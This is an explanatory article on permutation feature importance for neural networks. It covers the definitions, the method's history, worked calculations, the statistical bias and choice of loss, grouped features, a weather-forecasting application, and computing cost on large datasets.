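# Permutation feature importance for neural networks: how it is computed, what it costs on large datasets, and how stable it is across training runs

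## What an importance score measures and where the permutation method came from

Permutation feature importance measures how much a trained predictive model relies on each of its inputs. An analyst shuffles the values in one column of a data table, runs the model on the altered table and records how much its error rises. The larger the rise, the more the model's accuracy depended on that column. The analyst does not change the model or need access to its inner workings, so the same procedure works for linear regressions, forests of decision trees and neural networks. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) mentions that the scores can show which inputs need precise measurement or under what conditions a model is likely to fail.

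### Trained networks, seeds and folds

A feature is one input variable of a model, such as the column of patients' ages in a table. A neural network computes its prediction for a row by passing the row's features through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. A training algorithm sets the weights, of which there may be thousands or millions. It predicts the outcomes for a batch of rows, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The weights no longer change after training, and permutation importance treats the network only as a fixed function from features to a prediction.

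Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. For a numerical outcome, it is often the squared difference between the prediction and the true value, averaged over rows. A flexible network can fit peculiarities of its training rows that will not recur elsewhere, so analysts measure loss on held-out data, which are rows not used in training. It usually makes sense to measure importance on held-out data too, as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) advises, because the score depends on the model's error.

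Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, distinguish two sources of chance in training. The training data are a random sample, and the training process itself involves random choices. For a neural network, these choices include the starting weights and the order in which the algorithm works through the data. A seed is the number that fixes these choices, and a training run is one complete training with a given seed and training set. Training on the same data with a different seed produces a network with different weights but quite possibly almost the same error.

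Cross-validation is a common way to get held-out predictions for a whole dataset. The analyst divides the data into equal parts, called folds, and trains one model per fold on all the rows outside it. Each row is therefore held out once. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their rows, so agreement among the five models is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been trained on separate data.

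In a linear regression, a coefficient of 3 means that the prediction rises by 3 when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed, and statistical theory supplies a standard error for the coefficient. A neural network has no such number, because each feature enters through many weights and its effect depends on the values of the other features. Swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, even changes the list of weights without changing the predictions. Molnar and colleagues write that neural networks lack a mapping from their parameters to properties of the process that generated the data. Ecologists encountered this problem early. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, report that networks were becoming more popular in ecology but were labeled a "black box" because they seemed to explain so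 little about what each input contributed. Permutation importance avoids the problem of interpreting weights by using only the network's predictions.

### Three meanings of "important"

Asking how important a feature is can mean asking about one fitted model, a training procedure, or the world. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish the three in *xplainfi*, a paper on a software package for computing importance scores, using terms that have become fairly standard. Model importance is how much one trained model relies on the feature. Learner importance is the average importance over the models that a training procedure would produce from new samples and new seeds. Population importance is the importance the feature would have for the best possible predictor of the outcome, a predictor that is never available in practice.

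An artificial example shows that the model, learner and population importance of a feature can differ and all be correct. Suppose a table holds the same temperature twice, as features x₁ and x₂, from two sensors that always agree. The temperature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome equals it. One training run might yield a network that predicts from x₁ alone, with zero squared error. Shuffling x₁ turns each row's prediction into an unrelated row's temperature. The expected squared difference between two independent values of variance 1 is 2, so the model importance of x₁ is 2. Another seed might yield a network that uses only x₂, for which the model importance of x₁ is 0. (For a network that averaged the two sensors, it would be 0.5, because shuffling x₁ would cause errors half as large, and their squares would be a quarter as large.) If half of all runs settle on x₁ and half on x₂,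 the learner importance of x₁ is 1. The population importance of x₁ is 0, because the best possible predictor does just as well without the first sensor.

That last figure uses the definition in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020), by Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues. They choose a measure V of how well a function predicts, for example the share of the outcome's variance that it explains, and define the importance of feature j as

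V(best function of all features) − V(best function of all features except j).

The difference cannot be negative, because a function with access to a feature does not have to use it. Williamson and colleagues wanted a quantity that depends on the data and not on any algorithm, since a highly predictive feature can look unimportant only because a given algorithm makes little use of it.

Molnar and colleagues define the population target differently. They hold the true function fixed, meaning the one that gives the expected outcome for every combination of features, and shuffle the feature in its input. The two definitions can give very different values. If the second sensor is slightly noisy, with an error of variance 0.1, and the outcome still equals x₁, the true function now uses x₁ alone, and shuffling x₁ raises its squared error from 0 to 2. Removing x₁ raises the lowest achievable error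 only to about 0.09, because the noisy sensor predicts the outcome nearly as well. A feature's "true" importance therefore depends on which definition is used.

Burk and colleagues give a small simulation in which model and population importance differ for a more ordinary reason. They generated 5,000 rows in which the outcome equals 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise. A third feature, x₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but adds no information about the outcome once x₁ is known, so its population importance is exactly zero by either definition. They trained a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, and shuffled each feature on held-out rows. The mean squared error rose by 6.67 for x₁, 1.82 for x₃ and 0.15 for x₂, which the forest had used as a partial stand-in for x₁. They then switched to boosted trees, which are decision trees trained one after another to correct the remaining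 error. On the same data, averaged over ten resampled training sets, the score of x₂ fell from about 2 percent of x₁'s score to less than 0.1 percent. Neither model was a neural network, but the calculation is not specific to trees.

Which of the three to measure depends on the purpose. *One Permutation Is All You Need* (Dorador, 2025), which focuses on auditing models already in use, treats them as different questions that may deserve different answers. An auditor who must say what a deployed credit model relies on needs model importance, and doesn't need to consider the models that other seeds might have produced. A scientist who wants to learn about phytoplankton or disease needs population importance, and usually has to approach it through learner importance. Because the best possible predictor is out of reach, Burk and colleagues recommend approximating it with a strong learner, either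 tuned over several kinds of model or assembled from them. A scientist who shuffles the columns of a single trained network gets only model importance, even if the resulting paper interprets it more broadly. As Molnar and colleagues point out, any interpretation of a fixed model leaves out the variation that comes from training.

### Retraining instead of shuffling

Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), which Lei and colleagues proposed in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), is the increase in prediction error after retraining the model without the feature. The retrained model can use the remaining features to compensate for the missing one, whereas permutation importance shuffles the feature's values without retraining the model.

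With the two identical sensors, LOCO gives x₁ a score of 0 whichever sensor the original network used. Fisher and colleagues describe the retraining comparison as a measure of "algorithm reliance". They object to any other interpretation because the score depends on two models and so does not measure how much either one relies on the feature. LOCO also requires at least one extra training run per feature, which can be infeasible for a large network and a dataset with many features.

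The choice also matters on real data. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features over 731 days. The forest explained 90 percent of the variance in test data. Permutation importance and LOCO both placed temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the top six features, but in different orders. Dorador argues that such disagreement doesn't count against shuffling. If the target is one fitted model, it doesn't matter whether other features could have replaced a given one, and the method should ignore correlations between features. That seems right about the target, but it leaves open whether predictions on shuffled rows, some of which could never occur, are a sensible way to measure the model's reliance on a feature.

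### Reliance is not cause

Burk and colleagues warn that an importance score does not imply that the feature has a causal effect on the outcome. A substance that a disease releases into the blood may well rank first in a diagnostic network, but removing it might not cure the disease. The network relies on the substance because it carries information about the disease, which a feature can do whether it is a cause or an effect.

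A model can rely on a feature that carries no information about the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a case with two identical features, x₁ and x₂, that are unrelated to the outcome. The features and the outcome all have variance 1, and the model predicts x₁ − x₂. On every real row this difference is zero, which is the best available prediction, and the expected squared error is 1. After x₁ is shuffled, the two terms no longer cancel and the error rises to 3, so x₁ has an importance of 2. The case is contrived, but a network could in principle contain cancelling effects like these, and its held-out error would not reveal them.

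A relevant feature can also score zero. If a feature affects only the spread of the outcome and not its average, a model with the lowest possible squared error can ignore it, and shuffling the feature then doesn't change the model's error.

### From added noise to shuffled columns

Early studies of input importance in neural networks disturbed the inputs by adding noise rather than permuting them, and Fisher and colleagues cite a series of these beginning in 1997. One is *Developing an empirical model of phytoplankton primary production* (1999), in which Scardi and Harding modelled the growth of microscopic algae in Chesapeake Bay. They trained one network with three inputs and another with twelve. Both did better than conventional empirical models, but only the larger one was truly accurate. The paper includes a sensitivity analysis, which helps show which inputs matter. In *Review and comparison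 of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven ways of judging inputs to ecological networks, including calculations from the connection weights and from the derivatives of the output.

Adding noise to a feature requires choosing how much to add. A little noise leaves most of the feature's information in place, while a lot produces values unlike any in the data. Shuffling the feature's column avoids this choice because it keeps the same values and breaks only their link to the rows.

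Leo Breiman introduced the shuffling method in *Random Forests* (2001), where he called a shuffled variable "noised". Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of the rows, which leaves some rows unused. For each tree, Breiman shuffled one variable among the unused rows and ran them down the tree. He then took the majority vote for each row from the trees that had not trained on it, and computed how much the forest's misclassification rate had risen. He needed only one run of 1,000 trees and no separate test set.

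Breiman called the approach "only a beginning", and his examples already show the problem with duplicate information. In a dataset on diabetes, shuffling ranked variable 2 far ahead, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. Breiman checked this ranking by training forests on selected variables. Variable 2 alone gave an error of 29.7 percent, against 23.1 percent for all variables together. Adding variable 8 reduced the error only to 29.4 percent, whereas adding the lower-ranked variable 6 reduced it to 26.4 percent. He attributed this to variable 8 repeating part of the information in variable 2. A forest trained on both uses both, so shuffling either one raises the error, but a model that has one gains little from the other. In a second dataset, the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, shuffling a single vote tripled the error in telling Republicans from Democrats. Retraining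 agreed with the ranking in this case, since a forest trained on that vote alone had an error of 4.3 percent, about the same as with all sixteen.

Breiman's procedure was specific to forests because it shuffled the inputs of each tree separately. Fisher and colleagues shuffled the inputs of the model as a whole, so their definition applies to any model that makes predictions from features. They named the quantity "model reliance" and wrote it as a ratio, so a value of 2 means that the loss doubles when the feature is shuffled, though they note that a difference would also work. Their larger aim was to describe importance across many models instead of just one. Many models may fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different features, so they proposed reporting the range of reliance across the Rashomon set, the set of all models of a given kind whose error is within a small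 margin of a reference model's.

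## How the score is computed

Computing permutation importance requires a trained model, a table of rows with known outcomes, and a loss. The steps below follow the outline in *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, restated for a loss, where lower is better.

1. Run the model on the unaltered table and compute the average loss. This is the original loss.
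2. Choose a feature and shuffle its column at random, leaving the other columns and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the model on the altered table and compute the average loss again.
4. Restore the column and repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles. The average of the resulting losses is the switched loss.
5. Compute importance = switched loss − original loss.
6. Do the same for every other feature.

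For measures where higher is better, such as accuracy, the importance is the original score minus the score after shuffling. Each repeat for each feature needs one forward pass per row, so the compute grows with the number of features and repeats.

In the ratio form that Fisher and colleagues prefer, a value of 1 means that shuffling leaves the loss unchanged, as does a difference of 0. The ratio has no units, so it can be compared across problems whose outcomes have different scales. However, Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018) point out in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* that the ratio becomes unstable when the original loss is close to zero. A rise in loss from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a ratio of 2, while an equal rise from 0.001 to 0.101 gives a ratio of 101. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is more stable in such cases and suggest dividing it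 by the variance of the outcome to put it on a common scale.

A ratio below 1, or a difference below 0, means that the model predicts better with scrambled values than with the real ones. This is often chance, because the scores of a feature that the model barely uses scatter around zero. It can also mean that the model has learned something false, for example that the outcome rises with a feature when it actually falls. Fisher and colleagues show that in many such cases a better model exists that ignores the feature, so a clearly negative score is a reason to look for a fault in the model. H2O, another machine-learning library, reports the absolute value of the difference, according to its page *Permutation Variable Importance*, which can make a harmful feature look useful.

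### A four-row example

Take the model 3x₁ + x₂ and four rows with (x₁, x₂) equal to (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 0) and (4, 1). The model predicts the outcomes 3, 7, 9 and 13 exactly, so the original loss is zero and the ratio is undefined. Suppose a shuffle reorders the x₁ values to 2, 1, 4, 3.

| Row | x₁ | x₂ | Outcome | New x₁ | New prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
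| 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 10 | 9 |

The mean squared error is 9, so x₁ has an importance of 9. The same reordering turns the x₂ column from 0, 1, 0, 1 into 1, 0, 1, 0. Every prediction is then wrong by 1, so x₂ has an importance of 1.

Suppose the shuffle had instead produced the order 3, 4, 1, 2. Each row receives a value of x₁ that differs from its own by 2, so each prediction is wrong by 6 and the importance of x₁ is 36. The x₂ column is still 0, 1, 0, 1, so its importance is 0. An analyst would conclude from this shuffle that the model ignores x₂, but from the order 2, 1, 4, 3 that x₁ matters nine times as much as x₂.

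Four rows can be shuffled into 24 possible orders. The score of x₁ ranges from 0, when every value stays in place, to 45, when the shuffle reverses the column. One order in six gives x₂ a score of 0.

A larger table reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. An example on scikit-learn's page fits a linear model to a diabetes dataset and shuffles each feature 30 times on held-out rows. The model's R², the share of the outcome's variance it explains, is 0.356. Shuffling a blood measurement labeled s5 lowers R² by 0.204 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.050 between shuffles. For body mass index, the average is 0.176 and the standard deviation 0.048. If the shuffles are independent and their scores roughly normal, a single shuffle of each feature would rank body mass index above s5 about one time in three. Averaging 30 shuffles reduces the standard deviation of each score to about 0.009,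 which separates the two features fairly well. These figures cover only the randomness from shuffling, not the randomness from choosing the rows and training the model.

### Using every pair of rows

The noise in a shuffle comes from which row happens to lend its value to which. Fisher and colleagues remove it by using every possibility. Each row receives the feature value of every other row in turn, and the switched loss is the average over all n(n − 1) combinations:

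switched loss = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ over all i ≠ k of loss(outcome of row i, prediction from the feature of row k and the other features of row i).

In the example, three of the six pairs of rows differ in x₁ by 1, two differ by 2 and one differs by 3. The average squared difference is (3×1 + 2×4 + 1×9)/6 = 20/6. Multiplying by the squared coefficient, 9, gives an importance of 30. For x₂, four of the six pairs differ by 1, so the importance is 4/6, or about 0.67.

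The all-pairs score is exact for the given rows, but a table of 100,000 rows would need about 10 billion forward passes per feature. Fisher and colleagues found a shortcut whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows, but it works for linear and additive models, which excludes most neural networks. Casalicchio and colleagues therefore treat the usual repeated shuffles as an approximation. The average over a handful of random shuffles estimates the average over all possible shuffles, which covers every pairing of rows equally often.

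Fisher and colleagues also give a cheaper estimator, which splits the table in half. Each row in the top half swaps feature values with its counterpart in the bottom half, so the whole calculation needs only n forward passes, as many as one shuffle. In the example, rows 1 and 2 swap with rows 3 and 4. That is the order 3, 4, 1, 2 again, with scores of 36 and 0. The estimator is noisy in so small a table, but it has no systematic error if the rows are independent draws from the same population. The example makes this easy to check, because there are only three ways to divide four rows into pairs:

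| How values move between rows | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 swaps with 2, 3 with 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 swaps with 3, 2 with 4 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 swaps with 4, 2 with 3 | 45 | 1 |
| Average of these three | 30 | 0.67 |
| All pairs of different rows | 30 | 0.67 |
| Average of all 24 shuffles | 22.5 | 0.5 |

A table sorted by date can violate the independence condition. If the rows run from January to December, the two halves differ by season, and every swap is between rows six months apart. Putting the rows in random order before splitting the table avoids this.

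### Why random shuffles score slightly low

The average over all 24 shuffles is lower than the all-pairs score because a random shuffle can leave some rows unchanged. Each row is equally likely to receive any of the n values, so it gets its own value back with probability 1/n. Over n rows this makes n × 1/n = 1 row on average, however long the table is. A row that keeps its value has the same loss as before and adds nothing to the importance. With probability 1 − 1/n, the row instead receives the value of some other row, each equally likely, and its expected contribution is then the average that the all-pairs formula computes. Hence

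expected score of a random shuffle = (1 − 1/n) × all-pairs score.

With four rows the factor is 3/4, which turns 30 into 22.5 and 0.67 into 0.5. Extra repeats don't correct this, because their average converges to 22.5. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022) prove the relation in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* and correct for it by multiplying the averaged score by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of rows. Using only shuffles that move every row would also correct it.

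The correction is the same for every feature, so it never changes a ranking, and with 1,000 rows it is 0.1 percent. It is larger when a program shuffles values only within the small batches of rows fed to the network, because n is then the batch size. Batches of 32 rows give scores that are about 3 percent too low. If the analyst uses the ratio, only the part of the score above 1 shrinks.

### What the score equals for a linear feature

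In one simple case, algebra gives the importance directly. Suppose the prediction is b·x plus a part that depends only on other features, x is independent of those features, and b is correct, meaning that the outcome really does rise by b on average for each unit of x. Let e be the model's error on a row, the outcome minus the prediction. Replacing x with the value x′ from another row changes the error to e + b(x − x′). Its average square is

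mean of e² + 2b × mean of e(x − x′) + b² × mean of (x − x′)².

The term on the left is the original loss. The middle term is zero because, with the correct coefficient, the error is unrelated to x. In the last term, the difference between two independent values has twice the variance of one value. Therefore

importance = 2b²·Var(x).

For x₁ in the four-row example, b is 3 and the sample variance is 5/3, which gives 30 again. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 makes the variance 1.25 and the importance 22.5, which is the average over random shuffles. The slight correlation between x₁ and x₂ in that table makes no difference because the model is exactly right. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves that if the true function is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, and the model equals it, each feature's importance is twice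 the variance of its curve, whatever the correlations.

The formula shows that importance depends on the data as well as the model. The coefficient of x₁ is three times that of x₂, and its variance is five times as large, so its importance is 3² × 5 = 45 times as large. If the same model were scored on rows in which x₁ hardly varied, the importance of x₁ would be close to zero. Similarly, age would have a low score in a table of 70-year-olds, even if the network relied heavily on it.

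If the model's coefficient b differs from the true coefficient β, the same algebra gives an importance of 2bβ·Var(x), which matches the general formula Fisher and colleagues derive for linear models. The importance is negative when b and β have opposite signs, and zero when β is zero, even though the model's predictions still change with x.

### Training rows or held-out rows

The case of β = 0 helps explain why the choice of rows matters. Suppose a network has overfitted and responds to a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. On held-out rows the real values are no better than shuffled ones, and the feature scores about zero. On the training rows, the network learned its response from a trend that was there by chance, so shuffling the feature raises the loss. For a linear model with least-squares coefficients, Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show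 that the expected score on the training rows is always 2b² times the feature's variance, whether or not the coefficient b reflects anything real. (The title refers to a different problem, the implausible rows that shuffling can create.)

The score on held-out rows measures how much a feature helps the model predict new data, while the score on training rows measures how much the model has learned to use the feature. An auditor might want both. A high score on training rows with a score near zero on held-out rows is a sign of overfitting.

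Dankers's chapter *PFI* compares scores computed on training rows and test rows, using boosted trees. The outcome depended on four independent features with different weights. For a well-tuned model, the ratios ran from 1 to 2.4 on test rows and from 1.1 to 4 on training rows. When Dankers deliberately made the model overfit, the test scores hardly changed and the training scores spread much wider, but the order of the features stayed the same in both. This is mildly reassuring about rankings, but all four features had real effects, so the experiment could not show whether a useless feature might rank above a useful one.

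Fisher and colleagues argue that measuring importance on the training rows can be legitimate, because the estimate's error has a limit that depends on the number of rows and the flexibility of the models considered. That limit is unlikely to be very useful for a large network, which is very flexible, so held-out rows are the safer default. The scikit-learn page advises checking the model's held-out performance before computing importances on either set of rows, because a feature that is unimportant to a bad model may be very important to a good one.

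### Which loss to use

Changing the loss changes the size of the scores and sometimes their order. In scikit-learn's diabetes example, R² and mean squared error give identical rankings. This agreement is no extra evidence, because R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by a constant, so the rankings have to match. With mean absolute percentage error, s5, body mass index and blood pressure keep their order, but sex, which came fourth with the other two measures, no longer scores more than two standard deviations above zero.

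Taking the square root of the loss keeps the features in the same order but changes the ratios between their scores. H2O's default for numerical outcomes is the root of the mean squared error, which would turn the scores of 30 and 0.67 in the four-row example into about 5.5 and 0.8. One feature is therefore "45 times as important" as another only under a particular loss.

For classification, accuracy is a coarse measure because it changes only when the predicted class changes. In a two-class problem, shuffling a feature might lower the probability a network assigns to the correct class from 0.95 to 0.6. The prediction is still correct, so accuracy stays the same, but the logarithmic loss (the negative natural logarithm of that probability) rises from 0.05 to 0.51.

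An odd result in Varma's *Embedded Methods for Feature Selection in Neural Networks* (2020) may come from this coarseness. Varma ranked the inputs of three-layer networks by the drop in accuracy on training rows, with ten shuffles per feature, and then trained new networks on only the top or bottom tenth of the features. For images of handwritten digits, in which each of the 784 pixels is a feature, test accuracy was 89.3 percent with the top tenth, 86.7 percent with the bottom tenth, and an average of 71.4 percent with ten random selections of the same size. Varma attributes the small gap between top and bottom to correlated features, which share their importance, but that doesn't explain why the bottom tenth did better than the random selections. Pixels at the edges that are blank in every image score exactly zero, so the bottom tenth probably consisted largely of informative pixels with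 scores slightly below zero.

Accuracy is also a poor choice when one class is rare. If 1 percent of the objects in a survey are quasars, a model that never predicts a quasar is 99 percent accurate. *The miniJPAS survey quasar selection V* (2025) uses three other measures to evaluate an algorithm that combines the outputs of several classifiers. Purity is the share of objects labeled as quasars that are quasars, completeness is the share of quasars that the algorithm finds, and the F1 score, the paper's main measure, combines the two. An analyst can compute several measures from the same predictions on the shuffled data, so reporting more than one adds little work.

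### Shuffling columns that belong together

Some features take up several columns. A one-hot code, for instance, represents the day of the week as seven columns, with a 1 in the column for that day and zeros in the rest. Shuffling the Tuesday column alone creates rows with two days marked and rows with none. Applying the same reordering to all seven columns avoids this, because each row then receives a complete day code from another row. The definitions of Fisher and colleagues and of Casalicchio and colleagues already allow this, since a "feature" in their formulas can be any set of columns.

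The same applies to measurements over time. If a row holds 24 hourly temperatures, moving all 24 between rows together keeps each day's sequence intact and measures how much the network relies on the whole series. Shuffling only the 3 p.m. column measures how much it relies on that hour when the other 23 are available, and may create an impossible jump in the afternoon temperatures. If a network takes several maps as input channels, such as pressure and humidity, the analyst can swap an entire map between rows.

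Single pixels are rarely of interest in image models. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) divides 224 × 224 pixel images into 16 × 16 patches and moves all the pixels of a patch together from one image to another. This leaves 196 groups to score instead of 50,176 pixels. The quasar study groups its features by the classifier that produced them and shuffles each group ten times. The three most important groups all came from neural networks.

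A group's score is generally not the sum of its members' scores. The table below gives the importances for four models with squared error, where x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1. In the third row, the outcome is unrelated to the features and also has variance 1, as in Ewald and colleagues' example. In the other rows, the outcome equals the prediction.

| Prediction | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Both together |
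|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂, independent features | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2, identical features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| x₁ − x₂, identical features | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁ × x₂, independent features | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The separate scores add up only in the top row. With two identical sensors, the network still gets the temperature from one when only the other is shuffled, so the separate scores understate how much it relies on temperature. For x₁ − x₂, shuffling the pair together preserves the cancellation, and the spurious importance disappears. The product is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Shuffling either feature destroys the whole interaction, so its importance counts in full toward both scores, according to lecture slides by SLDS LMU, a data science group at the University of Munich. It is therefore usually wrong to present permutation importances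 as percentages of a total.

### A weather-forecasting example

Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, applied the method to networks that correct temperature forecasts. Weather services run a physical model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the resulting forecasts have systematic errors. Rasp and Lerch used sets of 50 such forecasts, made 48 hours ahead, for 537 weather stations in Germany. The full set of inputs included the mean and spread of the forecasts for temperature and 17 other weather variables, the station's position and altitude, and the altitude of the corresponding point in the physical model.

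Rasp and Lerch's networks predicted a normal distribution for the temperature. The loss was the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a predicted distribution lies from the observed value. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the absolute error. Rasp and Lerch held out the 2016 data, which had 182,218 rows. They shuffled one input at a time across all stations and days and recorded the rise in the average loss. With so many rows, the values that a shuffle leaves in place lower the score by a negligible amount, and the result of a single shuffle is far less noisy than in a small table.

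They compared the scores for three designs. The first was a linear network with no hidden layer, the layer of nonlinear units between inputs and outputs. The second added two numbers for each station, learned during training, that could capture local peculiarities. The third had both the station numbers and a hidden layer. After training on data from 2007 to 2015, the networks had losses of 0.91, 0.87 and 0.78 on data from 2016, against 1.16 for the uncorrected forecasts.

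The mean temperature forecast scored so much higher than the other inputs that Rasp and Lerch divided its score by ten in their plot. In the linear network, the altitudes of the station and the model's grid point came next, which makes physical sense because nothing else in the data corrected for the height difference between them. Solar radiation and the humidity higher in the atmosphere were the only other inputs with notable scores.

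Adding the station numbers lowered the score of station altitude. Altitude affects the temperature at a station as much as before, but the network could now store that information in the learned numbers, which stayed in place when Rasp and Lerch shuffled the altitude column. Shuffling altitude, position and station numbers as one block would have measured how much the network relied on knowing the station.

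Adding the hidden layer raised the scores overall and spread them more evenly. Both altitudes, cloud cover, and the flows of heat between the ground and the air gained importance. A network with a hidden layer can use interactions between inputs, and each interaction counts toward the score of every input involved, which may explain part of the rise. Random variation between training runs is less likely to explain the differences between designs, because Rasp and Lerch averaged ten networks with different starting weights for each design.

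## Computing cost on large datasets and how to reduce it

The network has to run over the whole table once to give the original loss, and once more for every shuffle of every feature. With p features and K repeats,

passes over the table = 1 + p × K.

For n rows this makes n(1 + pK) forward passes. Rearranging a column takes little time by comparison.

For a table of 10 million held-out rows and 200 features, permutation importance with 10 repeats per feature requires 2,001 passes over the table, including one for the baseline score. That is about 20 billion row evaluations, which take 5.6 hours on a network that evaluates a million rows per second. Doing the same for 50 networks takes 11.6 days.

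Training the network may well take less time than the importance calculation. Training makes many complete runs over the training rows, called epochs. Each step makes a forward pass, then works backward through the layers to find how each weight affects the loss, which takes roughly as much computation as two more forward passes. Fifty epochs therefore take about as much computation as 150 forward passes over the training rows. With 10 million training rows, that is 25 minutes, so the importance calculation takes 13 times as long as training. If the held-out rows are only a fifth of all the data, it still takes about 3 times as long.

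LOCO's 200 retrainings would take about 3.5 days in this example, 15 times as long as permutation importance. Burk and colleagues also recommend several refits per feature when training involves random choices, as it does for neural networks, which would multiply the computing time again.

The all-pairs score is impractical at this size because each feature would need about 100 trillion forward passes, which would take a little over three years.

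| Calculation | Passes over 10 million rows | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Training one network for 50 epochs | about 150 | 25 minutes |
| Permutation importance, one network | 2,001 | 5.6 hours |
| LOCO, one retraining per feature | about 30,000 | 3.5 days |
| Permutation importance, 50 networks | 100,050 | 11.6 days |
| All-pairs score, one network | about 2 billion | about 630 years |

### Measured running times

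Published timings mostly come from small models. Burk and colleagues timed several packages on a regression problem with 5,000 rows and 5, 10 or 20 features, running each setting 25 times. They used only linear models, to time the importance calculation rather than the model. With 50 repeats per feature, the Python package fippy was the slowest, followed by the R package iml, while vip was only slightly slower than their own package, xplainfi. The largest of these jobs needs at most about 5 million forward passes, each a weighted sum of 20 numbers, so the differences mostly reflect how efficiently each package copies and shuffles tables. With a large network, the forward passes take most of the time, and the choice of package should matter less.

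Dorador's timings show the same kind of overhead. In tests with linear regressions, scikit-learn took an average of 17.1 milliseconds to shuffle every feature once and 98.4 milliseconds to shuffle every feature ten times. If every round of shuffles takes the same time, each round takes about 9 milliseconds and each run has a fixed overhead of about 8 milliseconds, which is negligible in a job that takes hours.

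### Using fewer rows

An importance score is an average over rows, and a random sample of the rows may estimate it well enough. How many rows are enough depends on how close together the features are. To compare features A and B, the analyst shuffles each in turn and, for every row, subtracts the loss with B shuffled from the loss with A shuffled. The row's original loss cancels out. Let d be the average of these differences, which is the gap in importance, and s their standard deviation from row to row. With m rows, the standard error of the gap is s/√m. For the gap to be two standard errors wide, d must equal 2s/√m, so

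m = 4s²/d².

If s is 1 and the gap is 0.01, the analyst needs 40,000 rows. If the gap is 0.001, the analyst needs 4 million. The size of the full table doesn't appear in the formula, so 40,000 rows are enough for a gap of 0.01 whether the table has 100,000 rows or 10 billion.

In the worked case, sampling 100,000 of the 10 million rows cuts the time for one network from 5.6 hours to 200 seconds, and for 50 networks from 11.6 days to 2.8 hours. With s equal to 1, the sample is large enough to distinguish features whose importances differ by about 0.006 or more. The full table could distinguish importances that differ by 0.0006, but few decisions depend on differences that small.

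The formula gives the minimum number of rows. With 4s²/d² rows, the sample ranks the two features correctly about 98 percent of the time, but the observed gap exceeds two standard errors only half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about twice as many rows. The formula also slightly underestimates the number needed because it treats the rows as independent, although permutation moves each row's value to another row. The analyst can estimate s and d from a pilot run on perhaps 10,000 rows, which takes a thousandth of the computation of the full calculation.

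The sample has to be random, since the first 100,000 rows of a table sorted by date may all come from one season. Two features being compared should be scored on the same rows, or differences between the samples will add noise to the gap between their scores. If one class makes up 1 percent of the data, a sample of 100,000 rows contains only about 1,000 examples of it. The analyst can sample that class more heavily and reduce the weight of its rows in the average.

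The *permutation_importance* function in scikit-learn has a setting for how many rows to draw in each repeat. According to its documentation, drawing fewer rows keeps the method tractable on large datasets but may make the importance estimates less accurate. By default, the function uses every row and five repeats.

### More rows or more repeats

The same number of forward passes can go to many rows shuffled once or to fewer rows shuffled several times. Two kinds of noise affect the choice. One comes from which rows are in the sample, and the other from how a shuffle happens to pair them. More repeats reduce only the pairing noise, while more rows reduce both. For m rows and K repeats, the variance of a score is approximately

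(a + b/K)/m,

where a measures the noise from the choice of rows and b the noise from the pairing. If the budget allows B forward passes per feature, then m = B/K and the variance is (aK + b)/B. This is smallest when K is 1.

For example, suppose the outcome equals x plus noise, x and the noise are both normally distributed with variance 1, and the model predicts x. The importance of x is then 2, and the squared errors give a = 12 and b = 8.

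| Rows | Repeats | Forward passes on shuffled rows | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.035 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.014 |

Ten repeats reduce the noise by a fifth, but using ten times as many rows takes the same computation and reduces it by two thirds. Repeats are still useful when the analyst has already used every row of a small held-out set.

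Error bars computed from repeated shuffles can mislead for the same reason. Suppose the analyst shuffles x ten times on the same 10,000 rows and gets a standard error of about 0.009 from the spread of the ten scores. A new sample of rows would typically move the score by 0.036, four times as much. The smaller figure only describes the uncertainty in the score for those particular rows.

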